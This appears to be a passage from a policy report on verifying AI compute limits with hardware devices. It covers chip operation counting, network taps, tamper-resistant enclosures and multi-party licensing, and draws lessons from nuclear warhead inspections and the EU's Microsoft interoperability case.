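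Recomputation can confirm that the chip did the declared work, but it doesn't rule out additional, undeclared work. A cautious verifier could therefore assume that the chip ran at its maximum speed whenever it was switched on. If the maximum is P operations a second and the chip was on for t seconds, it did at most Pt operations. The guarantee processor can measure t with its own clock, so it needs only P from the chip maker. This method can overestimate the work done. If a training run used 40% of the chip's maximum speed, the verifier would count 2.5 times the actual number of operations. A hidden faster mode would defeat the method, as it would defeat the export thresholds.

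Once each chip has a reliable count, the counts have to be combined. Adding the totals can count the same work twice, because chips pass data back and forth. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each message carried a single total, A would add the 3,000 it received to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, although the two chips did only 3,000 operations between them.

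To avoid this, each interlock keeps a separate entry for every chip that has contributed to its data, and sends the whole record with each message.

| Event | Record at A | Record at B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A does 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | Empty |
| A sends its result to B, which does 1,000 more | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result back to A | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |

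When a message arrives, the interlock compares the two records entry by entry and keeps the larger number. If Lᵢ(s) is the entry for chip s in interlock i's record, a message from interlock j changes it to

max(Lᵢ(s), Lⱼ(s)).

A chip's count can only rise, so the larger number is the more recent one. The sum of all the entries is the number of operations that could have contributed to the result. It excludes work whose results the chip never passed on, such as failed attempts to produce training examples.

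Petrie and Aarne estimate that a record covering a million chips would be about 30 megabytes. A fast network card could send it in about 0.3 milliseconds, which would add little to the time for a large transfer but would noticeably delay a short message. In very large clusters, some devices could summarise the counts for a group of chips.

At the end of the run, the devices can sign a certificate stating only that the model took fewer than a certain number of operations. The detailed records stay with the developer.

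### Hiding earlier work in new data

An owner could try to evade the limit by splitting a training run into stages. The owner would train a model up to the limit, save it, and restart the chips, which resets their counters, then load the partly trained model back in, disguised as ordinary training data.

The interlock can make this harder by recording the size and fingerprint of all data that enters from outside. An auditor could later inspect samples of the data that matches a fingerprint and confirm, for example, that it was a collection of human writing. This check is less private than the count because the auditor sees some of the training data.

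Alternatively, the device could accept a large input only if someone had registered its fingerprint a set time earlier. With a limit of 10^26 operations and a three-month delay, a run of 10^27 operations would need ten stages and more than two years of waiting. An honest developer's new training data would face the same delay unless an auditor cleared it sooner.

A developer could also train several models separately, each below the limit, and combine them into one larger system. Petrie and colleagues accept that the devices could not easily detect this. They expect that using smaller models would limit what the combined system could do, and suggest setting limits low enough to account for such combinations. That is a reasonable precaution, but it relies on a prediction about AI research rather than on anything the hardware can measure.

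### Network taps and trusted clusters

Baker and colleagues describe other ways of checking AI chips from outside, and explain why a verifier might not want to rely on features inside them. They interviewed 18 experts, including hardware security specialists. One said it was very difficult to persuade hardware companies to give up speed for security. Fixing a weakness can also delay a product's release. The results are visible in server processors, where researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies in 2024 alone.

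Some of these flaws are in the circuits, so no software update can fix them. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A separate checking device could come from a factory the verifier trusts, would not have to compete on speed, and would be much cheaper to replace. It could still be insecure, though. Baker and colleagues note that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high-level certificate.

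The simplest device considered is a network tap, which copies a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers. Unlike an interlock, it doesn't have to control or encrypt the traffic. The verifier later checks whether the sample is consistent with the work the owner declared.

This check can take place in a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides help secure. The verifier supplies and protects the computers, while the prover controls the building around them and everything that leaves it. The prover brings in the code, data and saved models for randomly chosen parts of a training run. The cluster repeats those parts to check whether the results approximately match, and the verifier leaves with only a small, agreed amount of information. The chip maker doesn't have to disclose anything new if the cluster uses the same type of chip as the prover.

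A verifier who suspects a back door in those chips could ask the prover to convert its code to run on different hardware. It could also imitate the original chips in software, but one expert estimated that this would take about 10,000 times as much computation, so it would be practical only for very small tests. Even with trustworthy chips, a dishonest prover might be able to construct a false training record that passes when the verifier repeats parts of the training. Tests for such forgeries are still a research problem.

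Encryption also limits a tap, which is useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the prover shares the key. The NVLink encryption that protects customers on Blackwell systems would therefore also let an owner hide violations by withholding the key. An interlock avoids this problem because it can check the data and then encrypt it itself, but it is much harder to build than a tap.

Taps that cover all the traffic between chips would have similar engineering problems to an NVLink interlock, because the connections are proprietary and sometimes share a package with the AI chip. Taps farther away would be easier to install but would miss more of the traffic. Using one device for every data-centre chip would require millions of devices, while using one per rack would require far fewer but give less precise results.

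Baker and colleagues propose combining recomputation with power sensors to check whether the declared jobs account for all the electricity used. They consider off-chip checks most suitable when a small amount of undeclared computing would do little harm. That may not stay true, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing.

### Work, money and time

Alongside their 2024 report, Petrie and colleagues described a project to build a proof of concept from ordinary parts for less than $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. The device was meant as a starting point for other researchers, not to meet all the security requirements. A prototype mentioned in the 2025 engineering study measures power use in detail. These measurements are useful evidence about a chip's activity, but they don't test the interlock.

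Petrie and Aarne divide the remaining development into four projects.

| Project | Estimated work |
| --- | --- |
| An enclosure that shows signs of tampering | 2 to 10 person-years |
| Study of existing network cards, then an open guarantee processor | 12 to 44 person-years |
| Recording and checking the chips' operations | About 24 person-years |
| Automatic checks on whether the records meet a rule | 14 person-years or more |

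That adds up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not including the work of combining the parts and installing them. Petrie and Aarne give a budget of $10 million to $100 million. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, propose a three-year public programme costing about $30 million. It would produce a prototype that works in realistic conditions, which chip companies would then turn into a product. They argue that companies are unlikely to do the early work alone, because none has the right combination of skills, resources and incentives.

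Development would cost about $30 million, the price of a thousand H100s, which is a weak reason for governments not to try. The schedule is a bigger obstacle. Petrie and Aarne thought a modified network card or new firmware could be deployed in two to four years if it proved easy to integrate. For a guarantee processor built into new AI chips, they estimated one to four years to change the leading designs, plus 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stopped being useful for the most advanced work. If chipmakers started in December 2026, the process would finish between 2030 and 2034.

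The goal in the 2025 study was large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build by 2030. Devices built into AI chips will come too late for much of that construction, which strengthens the case for a network card that owners can add later. The software may take less work than estimated because AI programming tools have improved quickly, but chip manufacturing and physical security tests are harder to speed up.

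### The enclosure

Companies have sold tamper-proof enclosures for small security processors for decades. A typical design surrounds the electronics with a fine conductive mesh and constantly measures the mesh's electrical properties. Drilling through the mesh changes the reading, which causes the device to erase its keys. A battery keeps the sensors working when the main power is off.

AI chips are harder to enclose because they produce so much heat. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues calculated that a copper wall two centimetres thick would make a 700-watt chip about 42°C hotter than the outside of the enclosure. They thought this might be manageable, but a Blackwell B200 produces up to 1,200 watts. Other options include a sealed loop of liquid inside the enclosure and a metal foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path for a probe.

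The chips also break down. Meta's training run for Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and hardware problems caused most of the unexpected interruptions. If each chip had its own enclosure, staff could replace a faulty chip in the usual way. An enclosure around a whole rack would be easier to design, but technicians would have to either open it for repairs, creating an opportunity for tampering each time, or leave broken chips inside and rely on spares.

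The 2024 report called it unclear whether a state could break into the best enclosures. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne had come to think that states probably could, though the cost per device was hard to estimate. They argue that the enclosure does not have to be perfect, as long as breaking it costs more than the owner would gain. This argument works well for a treaty with random inspections, because hiding a large training run would mean opening thousands of enclosures. It does not hold if one attack works cheaply on every device.

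Inspections also do little against a government that no longer cares about being caught. For that case, the enclosure could permanently disable the AI chip when it detected an intrusion. Charged capacitors could send a damaging voltage through the chip, and a third party could probably add them to existing products. Tiny fuses spread throughout the chip would be harder to bypass, but the chip maker would have to design them in. With either method, a false alarm would ruin an expensive chip, so the sensors would have to be extremely reliable.

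Someone could also divert AI chips before they reach the factory that adds the enclosures. The chip maker could prevent this by making each chip work only with its own guarantee processor, a protection that a third party could not easily add alone.

### Who may change the rules

A guarantee processor would enforce whichever rules are in its firmware, so whoever controls firmware updates controls the rules. Under the proposal, the processor would accept an update only if at least k of n listed parties had signed it. If the parties were five governments and k was four, no three could impose a new rule on the other two. Petrie and Aarne would allow different thresholds for different changes, such as a simple majority for adjusting a number within an agreed range. Updates could also change the list of parties or the value of k, and those updates would need the strongest protection.

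An owner who refuses to install an update does little harm if the device only produces evidence, because its signed statements show which version it is using. A device that enforces rules needs a way to make owners update, so the proposal uses a licence that expires, perhaps after three months. Without a new licence, the device would stop the AI chip from working. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that requiring a licence for general use would be "effectively a remote off-switch". They add that this is the only reliable kind of off-switch, since an owner could block a shutdown command but could not forge a licence.

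Chinese officials raised a similar fear about the H20. Requiring several signatures only partly addresses it, because the rule that makes new restrictions hard to impose can make it easier to shut chips down. If each licence also needed signatures from four of the five governments, any two could stop every chip by refusing to sign. In general, if k of n governments must sign, n − k + 1 refusals are enough. The devices could instead accept a licence from any one government, but then each government could keep its own chips running whatever the others decided.

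One proposed remedy is a permanent set of basic permissions. If a licence expired, the chip could still work in a small cluster, or run models the parties had already approved as safe. This would limit the harm a hostile authority could do. But nobody could force owners to update these permissions, so any loophole in them could last as long as the chips did. If the permissions were too generous, the licence would have little force.

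Owners could also commit to a rule voluntarily. For example, two governments might each lock their chips to the same rule for a year and use the devices to prove it to each other. Neither could withdraw early, but they wouldn't have to give an outside body power over their chips. They would have to renew the commitment well before it expired, so that each had some warning if the other planned to leave.

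The proposal also addresses fears of surveillance. The devices would go into data centres, not personal computers, and could work without an internet connection. In the 2024 report, Petrie and colleagues argued that a determined government could already restrict chip sales to licensed cloud companies and order them to watch their customers. This is true for companies in that government's own territory, but it is less reassuring to a foreign buyer, because a licence requirement would give other governments power over chips they could not otherwise reach.

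A version that only produces evidence would avoid most of these problems, and rival governments would probably find it much easier to accept. Nobody could use it to switch off another country's chips, but it also would not stop a government from openly breaking the agreement. Mandatory licences would make leaving the agreement harder, but a country with its own chip factories could eventually leave by making AI chips without guarantee processors.

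## Warhead inspections: proving a claim about an object without revealing its design

A guarantee processor would have to satisfy both the government whose chips it monitors and the government that relies on its reports. Arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem since the 1990s. If a country promises to dismantle nuclear warheads, inspectors need to confirm that the warheads it takes apart are real. But they can't look inside, because the design is one of the owner's most closely guarded secrets and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids countries with nuclear weapons from helping others build them.

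US–Russian treaties mostly avoided the problem by counting missiles, submarines and bombers, which are hard to hide. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012), Glaser, Barak and Goldston argued that limits on stored weapons would require checks on the warheads themselves. Inspectors could check a few agreed attributes, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, or compare each warhead with a template, a reference warhead they already accept as genuine. Checking attributes can avoid the need for a secret reference object, but the two sides must agree on which properties are meaningful, and once they set the thresholds, the owner knows exactly which imitations will pass. NVIDIA similarly knew the export limits when it designed its H20 chip to fit just under them.

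### The information barrier

An information barrier is equipment that measures a secret object and shows the inspector only pass or fail. Britain and Norway began developing one together in 2007. The two countries' paper *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes the barrier's first field test, in June 2009. Norway played "Torland", a nuclear-armed state dismantling a bomb called Odin, and Britain supplied the inspectors from "Luvania", which had no nuclear weapons. Swapping roles kept real British secrets out of the exercise, and the teams used radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium.

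The barrier consisted of a radiation detector and a small electronic unit. The detector recorded the energies of gamma rays coming through the closed container, and a program compared them with those of the declared material. The unit then showed a green or red light and deleted the data. The inspectors used the barrier at four stages of the dismantlement and got a green light each time.

A later version measured real plutonium. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) explains that it checks whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 exceeds an agreed threshold:

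green light if N₂₃₉ / N₂₄₀ > R

Weapons plutonium is mostly plutonium-239. Its exact composition may be secret, but the owner can safely reveal that the ratio is above a threshold, R. The partners tested the device in 2012 on samples of several hundred grams at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland. In 2015 they considered it a research tool that was not yet ready for inspections.

They also published the algorithm, which let Reistad, Syed and colleagues (2019) study its robustness in *Investigating the method of UK*. Only the measurements were secret, and the checking procedure was public. Similarly, a compliance interface can be public while a chip's implementation stays secret.

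### Trusting equipment that the other side supplied

A host that supplies the equipment can easily fake a passing result. *Challenge Measurements for Authentication* (2009) describes a "hidden switch" that would let the host force the result it wanted, and notes that the information barrier would hide the switch from inspectors. Inspectors can't solve this by bringing their own device, because the host would fear that it secretly recorded the measurements. Each side would therefore like to be the last to examine the equipment in private.

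Random selection gives both sides much of what they want. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, set out the following procedure:

1. Both sides design the device together, and either can veto the design.
2. The host checks several identical copies to make sure that they will not leak secrets.
3. The inspectors randomly choose one copy for the measurement and at least one other to take home.
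4. They take the second copy apart in their own laboratory.
5. Both sides test the first copy at the host's site, then use it on the warhead.

Suppose the host supplies ten copies and the inspectors take nine home. The host can cheat only by altering exactly one copy and hoping that the inspectors leave it behind, which gives it a 10% chance of success. If the inspectors examine only one copy, the host does best by altering five. The chance that they use an altered copy and examine a sound one is then

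5/10 × 5/9 ≈ 28%.

These figures assume that the laboratory would recognise an altered copy and that nobody changes or swaps a device after the selection. The second condition is harder to ensure than it sounds. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues at Los Alamos warn in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool* that random selection allows the examination to happen at a better time and place but does not replace it, and that inspectors must keep track of both copies.

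A later British–Norwegian exercise, in December 2010, showed how easily this can go wrong. This time Norway sent the inspectors and Britain hosted. Mykkeltveit (2012), in *Semiannual Technical Summary*, reports that the inspectors randomly chose two sets of seals for a warhead container, then took one set away and destroyed it in testing. The host carried the other set in a clear plastic bag so the inspectors could watch it, but both sides lost sight of the seals at times before using them.

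The roles can also be reversed. In *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, the inspector makes the detectors and the host randomly picks some to test destructively.

Random selection would suit guarantee processors and network taps, since these could be small devices with published designs. It would be less useful for a closed AI chip. A government that took nine H100s home could look for differences between them, but if all nine shared a function, it would have no RTL (the code describing the chip's logic) to check that function against.

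### Was the object ever a warhead?

The green lights in 2009 showed that the containers held the declared radioactive material, but not that the material had come from an Odin bomb. Norway and the United Kingdom call this gap the "initialization problem". Seals, cameras and repeated measurements can establish that the object at the end of the process is the one that entered it, but inspectors still have to establish what that object was when it entered.

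The template method has the same difficulty, because an imitation would match a template that was itself an imitation. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* suggests that inspectors visit a missile base unannounced and randomly choose a deployed weapon as the reference. This is sensible because a country that armed its missiles with imitations would weaken its own defence. The same reasoning favours taking sample chips from a working data centre.

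The inspectors must then guard the reference warhead. Sandia National Laboratories (2015) noted that this adds significant constraints, because someone has to keep track of it between inspections.

### Sharing an abstraction instead of a design

To plan the exercises, the British and Norwegian teams had to discuss a weapons complex without describing a real one, so they used a generic model made of simple building blocks that any such complex might contain. American and Russian weapons laboratories also faced limits on what they could share. In December 1994 their governments agreed to exchange unclassified technical information about the safety and security of warheads, but not the warheads' classified designs.

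An abstract description lets two sides design procedures together, but it can omit the information an inspector most needs. In 2010 the British hosts refused to provide building plans and limited each visit to 75 minutes. The Norwegian inspectors thought "the facility" meant the room with the container, but the hosts meant the whole building, so the inspectors lost much of their time changing into protective clothing. They left without knowing whether someone could remove nuclear material by other routes.

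Gu and colleagues had similar trouble with NVIDIA's sparse diagrams of its security processors. A chip regulator could accept a block diagram in place of RTL for most of a chip, but the diagram should show every path that data could take around the compliance function. The maker could still keep the contents of each block secret.

### A measurement that never records the secret

An information barrier briefly holds secret measurements, so the host must worry about leaks and the inspector about tampering. In June 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method that never records the secret. Their *Nature* article, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, adapts the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

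One inspection method sends high-energy neutrons through a warhead towards an array of detectors. Dense parts block more neutrons, so the counts would normally form a picture of the design, like an X-ray. To prevent this, the host preloads each detector with a count chosen so that a genuine warhead should bring every detector to the same total. The detectors contain tiny liquid drops that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike them, so they need no electronics.

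The slides by Glaser and Goldston (2015), in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, show the steps:

1. The two sides agree on a public number, N, which is the count a detector would record with nothing in front of it.
2. The host secretly preloads two arrays. If it expects a genuine warhead to add Tᵢ bubbles to detector i, it preloads N − Tᵢ.
3. The inspector randomly decides which array to use on the reference warhead and which to use on the test object.
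4. Both objects receive the same exposure to neutrons.
5. The inspector reads all the detectors.

If the test object adds Mᵢ bubbles, the final count is

(N − Tᵢ) + Mᵢ.

For a true match, Mᵢ equals Tᵢ and every detector shows about N, so the inspector sees a uniform image with no trace of the warhead's shape.

For example, suppose N is 5,000 and a genuine warhead would add 1,800 bubbles at one position, so the host preloads 3,200. If someone has removed metal there and 2,100 bubbles are added instead, the total is 5,300. Random variation in a count of 5,000 is about √5,000, or 71, so a difference of 300 would stand out.

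If the host always preloaded exactly 3,200 bubbles, only the other 1,800 would vary, by about 42, and an inspector who saw enough readings could calculate the 1,800 from that variation. So the preload must also vary at random, so that the total varies just as an ordinary count of 5,000 would.

The inspector's choice in step 3 prevents a different kind of cheating. A host with an imitation warhead could preload one array to match it, but would not know which array the inspector would use on it. The wrong choice would produce an uneven image. Each round therefore gives the inspector at least a 50% chance of catching the host, and after k rounds the chance is

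1 − (1/2)^k,

or about 97% after five.

A mistake could still expose the design. If a detector were slightly out of position, the preload would no longer cancel the signal, and part of the image would appear. The host would want to inspect the detectors before releasing them, but the inspector would worry that the host might alter them. Glaser and Goldston suggest photographing the detectors first, without developing the film. The host could then check the detectors in private, and the inspector would later compare them with the photographs. The undeveloped film is a physical version of a commitment, which fixes information before anyone reveals it.

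### Simulations and laboratory tests

The 2014 results came from computer simulations. In one, the researchers removed 543 grams of tungsten, 7% of the total, from the outer ring of a test object, and the removal was visible in the final image. Their later simulations used slower neutrons to distinguish a plutonium sphere containing 93.7% plutonium-239 from one containing 81.2%. The genuine sphere would have added about 1,540 bubbles to each detector, but the inspector would never learn that number.

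*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) reported a laboratory demonstration that used neutrons and bubble detectors to compare arrangements of two-inch steel and aluminium cubes. The system could confirm that two arrangements matched without revealing their shape or composition. This was good evidence that the cancellation works outside a simulation, although the arrangements were much simpler than a warhead.

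Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed an alternative that also identifies particular isotopes. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016) proposed disguising the signal physically, without electronics or software. The host adds a layer of material whose composition only it knows, so the inspector sees the combined effect of the layer and the warhead. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) reported tests on stand-in objects, in which the method could distinguish "genuine" ones from hoaxes. But the researchers left open how to establish that the first template was authentic. In 2023, *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* still described the best protocol as not fully formulated.

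### Proving a property of a secret circuit

Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) credit the computer scientists Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff with introducing zero-knowledge proofs in the 1980s, long before anyone applied them to warheads. Glaser and colleagues note that any mathematical proof can be turned into a zero-knowledge proof. This matters for chips because a chip design is a digital file, and a mathematician could prove a statement about it such as "this circuit counts every operation."

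The maker would begin by committing to its design. It would combine the design file D with a secret random number r and publish the fingerprint

c = H(D, r),

where H is a hash function. Nobody could recover the design from c, and the maker could not later substitute a different one. Without r, a rival with a stolen file could check whether it was the real design by computing its fingerprint.

Next, the maker would compare the design with a public specification, S. For a simple circuit without memory, the claim is that no input x exists for which

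D(x) ≠ S(x).

Logicians call a condition unsatisfiable if nothing can meet it. Chip companies already use software to prove that a condition is unsatisfiable without trying every input. Such a proof would rule out a hidden trigger, like a 128-bit number that stops a chip from counting.

The proof is a long chain of small deductions. For instance, "p or q" and "not p or q" together imply q. If the circuit's description also implies "not q", the two conclusions contradict each other, so no input can break the rule. Anyone could check the chain, but its first statements describe the gates, so reading it would reveal the circuit.

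*Proving UNSAT in Zero Knowledge* (Luo, Antonopoulos and colleagues, 2022) shows how to check such a chain of deductions without reading it. The prover commits to every statement and turns each one into a polynomial, so that a valid deduction corresponds to an equation between polynomials. The verifier tests the equations at random points. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so a false equation is very unlikely to pass. The verifier learns the proof's dimensions but not the statements in it.

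A chip maker would also have to prove that its statements describe the design behind the published fingerprint. Otherwise, it could prove something about a different circuit. And because a chip has memory, the proof must cover more than one clock cycle. The maker could show that the counter is right at start-up, and that if it is right before any clock cycle, it is still right afterwards.

Such a proof would give a regulator more than an evaluation laboratory's certificate can, because no reviewer would see the design and rival governments could check the proof independently. Governments would still have to trust the specification, because a proof that a circuit meets a badly written rule is of little use.

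### The size of the designs

Published demonstrations have handled much smaller problems than checking an AI chip. Luo and colleagues used formulas from software checks, including some for Linux drivers and Intel cryptography modules. In 2024, *ZKSMT*, by Luick, Kolesar and colleagues, extended the approach to statements about integers, which can describe arithmetic more directly.

In 2020, Mouris and Tsoutsos published *Pythia*, a system for circuits in which a customer chooses inputs and the vendor proves that its secret circuit gives the right outputs. This is weaker than a proof covering all inputs, since the customer would find a hidden trigger only by happening to choose it as an input. They evaluated Pythia on a standard set of test circuits from 1985, the largest of which has about 3,500 gates.

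| Circuit | Logic gates | Compared with the largest 1985 test circuit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest circuit in the 1985 set | About 3,500 | 1 |
| Caliptra 2.1 | 1.64 million | About 470 times as large |
| H100, at four transistors a gate | About 20 billion | About 5.7 million times as large |

The H100 figure is rough because many of the chip's transistors store data instead of forming gates. The number of gates is also an imperfect guide to how hard a proof would be, because multiplication circuits, which are common in AI chips, can require enormous chains of deductions even when they are fairly small. Proving that a counter works is much easier, and a maker could do that without including the multipliers. But it would also have to prove that every multiplication reaches the counter, which depends on wiring across the whole chip.

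An information barrier for design files might be practical sooner than a zero-knowledge system. Two governments could jointly build a computer, load the secret RTL into it, run agreed checking software, show pass or fail, and erase everything. The computer could use ordinary verification tools, which handle much larger designs than zero-knowledge systems do. The governments would have to trust the machine, but they could choose its parts at random. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a larger version, a data centre that both sides have verified and that can run computations on private data.

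### Where the comparison with warheads fails

Computations have no signature as dependable as the radiation from plutonium, which an owner cannot change by rewriting software. Training a permitted model and training a forbidden one both mainly involve multiplying matrices, often on the same chips. Patterns in power use and network traffic can help inspectors tell the two apart, but an owner may be able to disguise these patterns. Inspectors also have no obvious template for comparison, because a forbidden training run may use a method that none of them has seen.

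A warhead that passes inspection and stays under seal remains a warhead, but a chip can switch to a different job in seconds, so inspectors would need continuous evidence of what it is doing. Harack and colleagues see the difficulty of making credible claims about computations as the central challenge for AI agreements, but they think a few years of serious effort could make rules for data centres verifiable, using devices that check the chips from outside.

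A zero-knowledge proof about a circuit also applies only to the design file that matches the fingerprint, so it would remain valid even if the factory made a different chip. The laboratory would still have to compare sample chips with the layout, but it could use the fingerprint to confirm that the maker had handed over the same file it committed to.

The neutron method could not replace that comparison because it shows far too little detail. It can compare two objects without revealing either, which a chip maker would want, but each detector in the 2012 simulations covered about one square inch, and the H100's entire die measures only about one and a quarter square inches.

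## The Microsoft server case: when published interfaces keep markets open

AI chip makers compete for customers, so an official check that worked only with NVIDIA's chips would favour NVIDIA, however good the check was. Arms-control researchers could design inspections without considering this problem, because countries do not compete to sell nuclear warheads. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, spent most of a decade on a similar problem after Microsoft withheld details of an interface that its rivals needed.

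### Servers that had to work with Windows

By the early 2000s, Windows ran on more than 90% of PCs. Offices connected those PCs to work group servers, which stored shared files, managed printers and controlled what each user could open. Microsoft also sold a server operating system, competing with Novell, Sun Microsystems and vendors of the open-source system Linux. PCs and servers communicate through protocols, the rules for the messages they exchange. A server that followed only some of Microsoft's protocols worked less well with Windows PCs.

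According to the Court of First Instance's *Microsoft Corp. v Commission of the European Communities* (2007), Sun wrote to Microsoft in September 1998 to ask for complete information on Active Directory, Microsoft's technology for managing users and their permissions. Microsoft replied that it already published the information, and suggested other ways to connect "with varying levels of functionality". Sun complained to the Commission that December.

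Rivals could also try to work out the protocols themselves. Gore and van Rooijen (2021), in *Ex Post Assessment of European Competition Policy*, describe evidence that such attempts had been expensive and had failed, and that Microsoft could undo any success by changing the protocols. Microsoft pointed to Samba, free software that lets other systems share files with Windows PCs, as proof that competitors could manage without its help. IBM and HP had indeed begun to use Samba, but its developers still needed Microsoft's documents to support Active Directory fully.

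The European Commission ruled against Microsoft on 24 March 2004. Its summary of the ruling, *Commission Decision of 24 May 2004* (2007), whose title gives the wrong month, put Microsoft's share of the work group server market above 50% on every measure. The €497 million fine also covered a separate offence, the bundling of a media player with Windows.

### Specifications without source code

The Commission gave Microsoft 120 days to provide "complete and accurate specifications" for the protocols its servers used to share files and printers and to manage users. Microsoft had to keep the specifications up to date and make them available to any company that wanted to develop a competing server system, but it could charge for them on "reasonable and non-discriminatory terms".

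Microsoft did not have to hand over its source code. A specification might state which message a PC sends when someone logs in and what a correct reply must contain, but a rival has to write its own program to produce that reply. A chip's compliance interface is separate from its implementation in the same way.

Microsoft argued that the order would let competitors clone its products. The Court of First Instance (2007), now called the General Court, disagreed because the Commission wanted rivals to offer servers that differed from Microsoft's in important ways. It also found that Microsoft had not shown that disclosure would significantly weaken its incentive to innovate.

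The court assumed that patents or other rights might protect the protocols, without settling whether they did. It held that a dominant company may still have to license its property in exceptional cases. The company's refusal to license must concern something indispensable, exclude effective competition, and keep a new product from customers who want it. Proving all this took almost nine years from Sun's complaint. A legislature that requires AI chips to support a compliance interface could avoid that delay by requiring in the same law that the interface be published.

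Microsoft offered to let licensees study its source code, but the European Commission considered this of limited use because code does not show which details another product has to match. Similarly, a chip maker that published all its RTL would still need to describe its compliance interface separately.

### Incomplete documents and high prices

In autumn 2005, Sun, Oracle, Novell and IBM examined Microsoft's documents under three-day evaluation agreements. That December, 20 months after the decision, the Commission took the preliminary view that the specifications were still incomplete. Network Computing's *Europe Threatens Microsoft With Daily Fines* reported that two reviews by the Commission's adviser, Professor Neil Barrett, supported this view. Microsoft submitted a revised version in November 2006, which contained more than 100 documents and 8,500 pages, according to *Microsoft Meets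 EC's Documentation Deadline* (Boulton, 2006).

The dispute over price lasted longer. Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, proposed sorting the protocols into silver, gold and platinum tiers. In May 2005 the two sides agreed on principles for setting the price. The price had to leave licensees with a workable business, and it could not include "strategic value" that came from Microsoft's market power. An assessor would ask whether Microsoft had created a protocol itself, whether the protocol was innovative, and what comparable technology cost.

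Microsoft cut its rates several times. In May 2007 it was asking for 0.5% of a licensee's net revenue for the documents alone, or 1% with patents. It argued that the companies already paying must have found its prices reasonable. The Commission answered that these companies had little choice, since they would otherwise have had only a marginal place in the market. The Commission also found no convincing evidence that more than a small part of the unpatented technology was innovative, and noted that comparable protocols were available for free.

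On 22 October 2007 Microsoft replaced the royalty on the documents with a single payment of €10,000. An optional worldwide patent licence cost 0.4% of net revenue.

| Offence | Period | Penalty | Average per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Withholding the protocols, bundling the media player | 1998 to 2004 | €497 million | Not a daily penalty |
| Incomplete documents | 187 days to 20 June 2006 | €280.5 million | €1.5 million |
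| Unreasonable prices | 488 days to 21 October 2007 | €899 million, later €860 million | €1.8 million |

Microsoft was the first company in fifty years that the Commission had to fine for failing to comply with an antitrust decision, according to King & Wood Mallesons. But Microsoft's sales averaged about €107 million a day, and the penalty for overcharging was less than 2% of that. A company might well pay that much to keep an advantage over its rivals.

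Agence Europe's *2008 Microsoft penalty payment upheld but reduced* (2012) reports that the court lowered the last penalty because the Commission had allowed Microsoft, until September 2007, to restrict how licensees distributed open-source products. This restriction was a serious obstacle for Samba, whose developers publish all their code.

### The monitoring trustee

The Commission needed technical help to judge thousands of pages of specifications. In October 2005 it appointed Barrett as monitoring trustee from four candidates Microsoft had proposed. Under the original decision, the trustee would have had access to Microsoft's staff, premises and source code without going through the Commission, and Microsoft would have paid all the trustee's costs.

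The court annulled those arrangements in 2007. It held that the Commission could consult an outside expert and share the evidence it had gathered, but could not give that expert investigative powers of his own or make Microsoft pay for his work. Barrett remained the Commission's adviser.

The trustee repeatedly found against Microsoft, which suggests that a reviewer can be independent even if the company under review proposed him. But his appointment had a weak legal basis, and the Commission has not appointed another trustee in a case of this type, according to Wolters Kluwer's *How Effective Have EU Antitrust Remedies Been under Regulation 1/2003?*. A law on AI chips should state what reviewers may see and who pays them, so that a court does not have to remove their powers three years later.

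### What happened to competition

The order came too late for most of Microsoft's rivals. Gore and van Rooijen give these shares of worldwide revenue from low-cost servers, a category that includes some machines that are not work group servers:

| Operating system | 2002 | 2008 | 2009 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Windows | 59.7% | 66.6% | 68.1% |
| Linux | 10.4% | 21.6% | 22.0% |
| Unix, including Sun's | 19.1% | 10.6% | 9.2% |
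| Novell's NetWare | 9.1% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Linux doubled its share, but nearly all of that growth came before competitors could use Microsoft's documents on acceptable terms, so the remedy can explain little of it. By early 2008 no company had taken a licence in order to build a competing server system. Quest, the first licensee, planned to connect Unix and Linux login systems to Windows servers. Novell had settled with Microsoft for $536 million and withdrawn from the case.

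Better terms brought more users. FSFE's *EU antitrust case over* (2007) reported that the Samba team decided in December 2007 to obtain the protocol information. A non-profit body paid the €10,000 on behalf of Samba and other free-software projects. The developers had to keep the documents confidential but could publish the code they wrote from them. In February 2008, Microsoft began publishing many protocols for free. According to a Microsoft lawyer, about fifty firms had signed protocol licences by 2012, and about ninety commercial products used the protocols.

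Gore and van Rooijen call the result mixed. They note that nobody knows what would have happened without the order, and that Microsoft's continued lead may be partly due to a good product. They also see a drawback in such remedies, since rivals who can use a shared interface have less reason to invent a better one.

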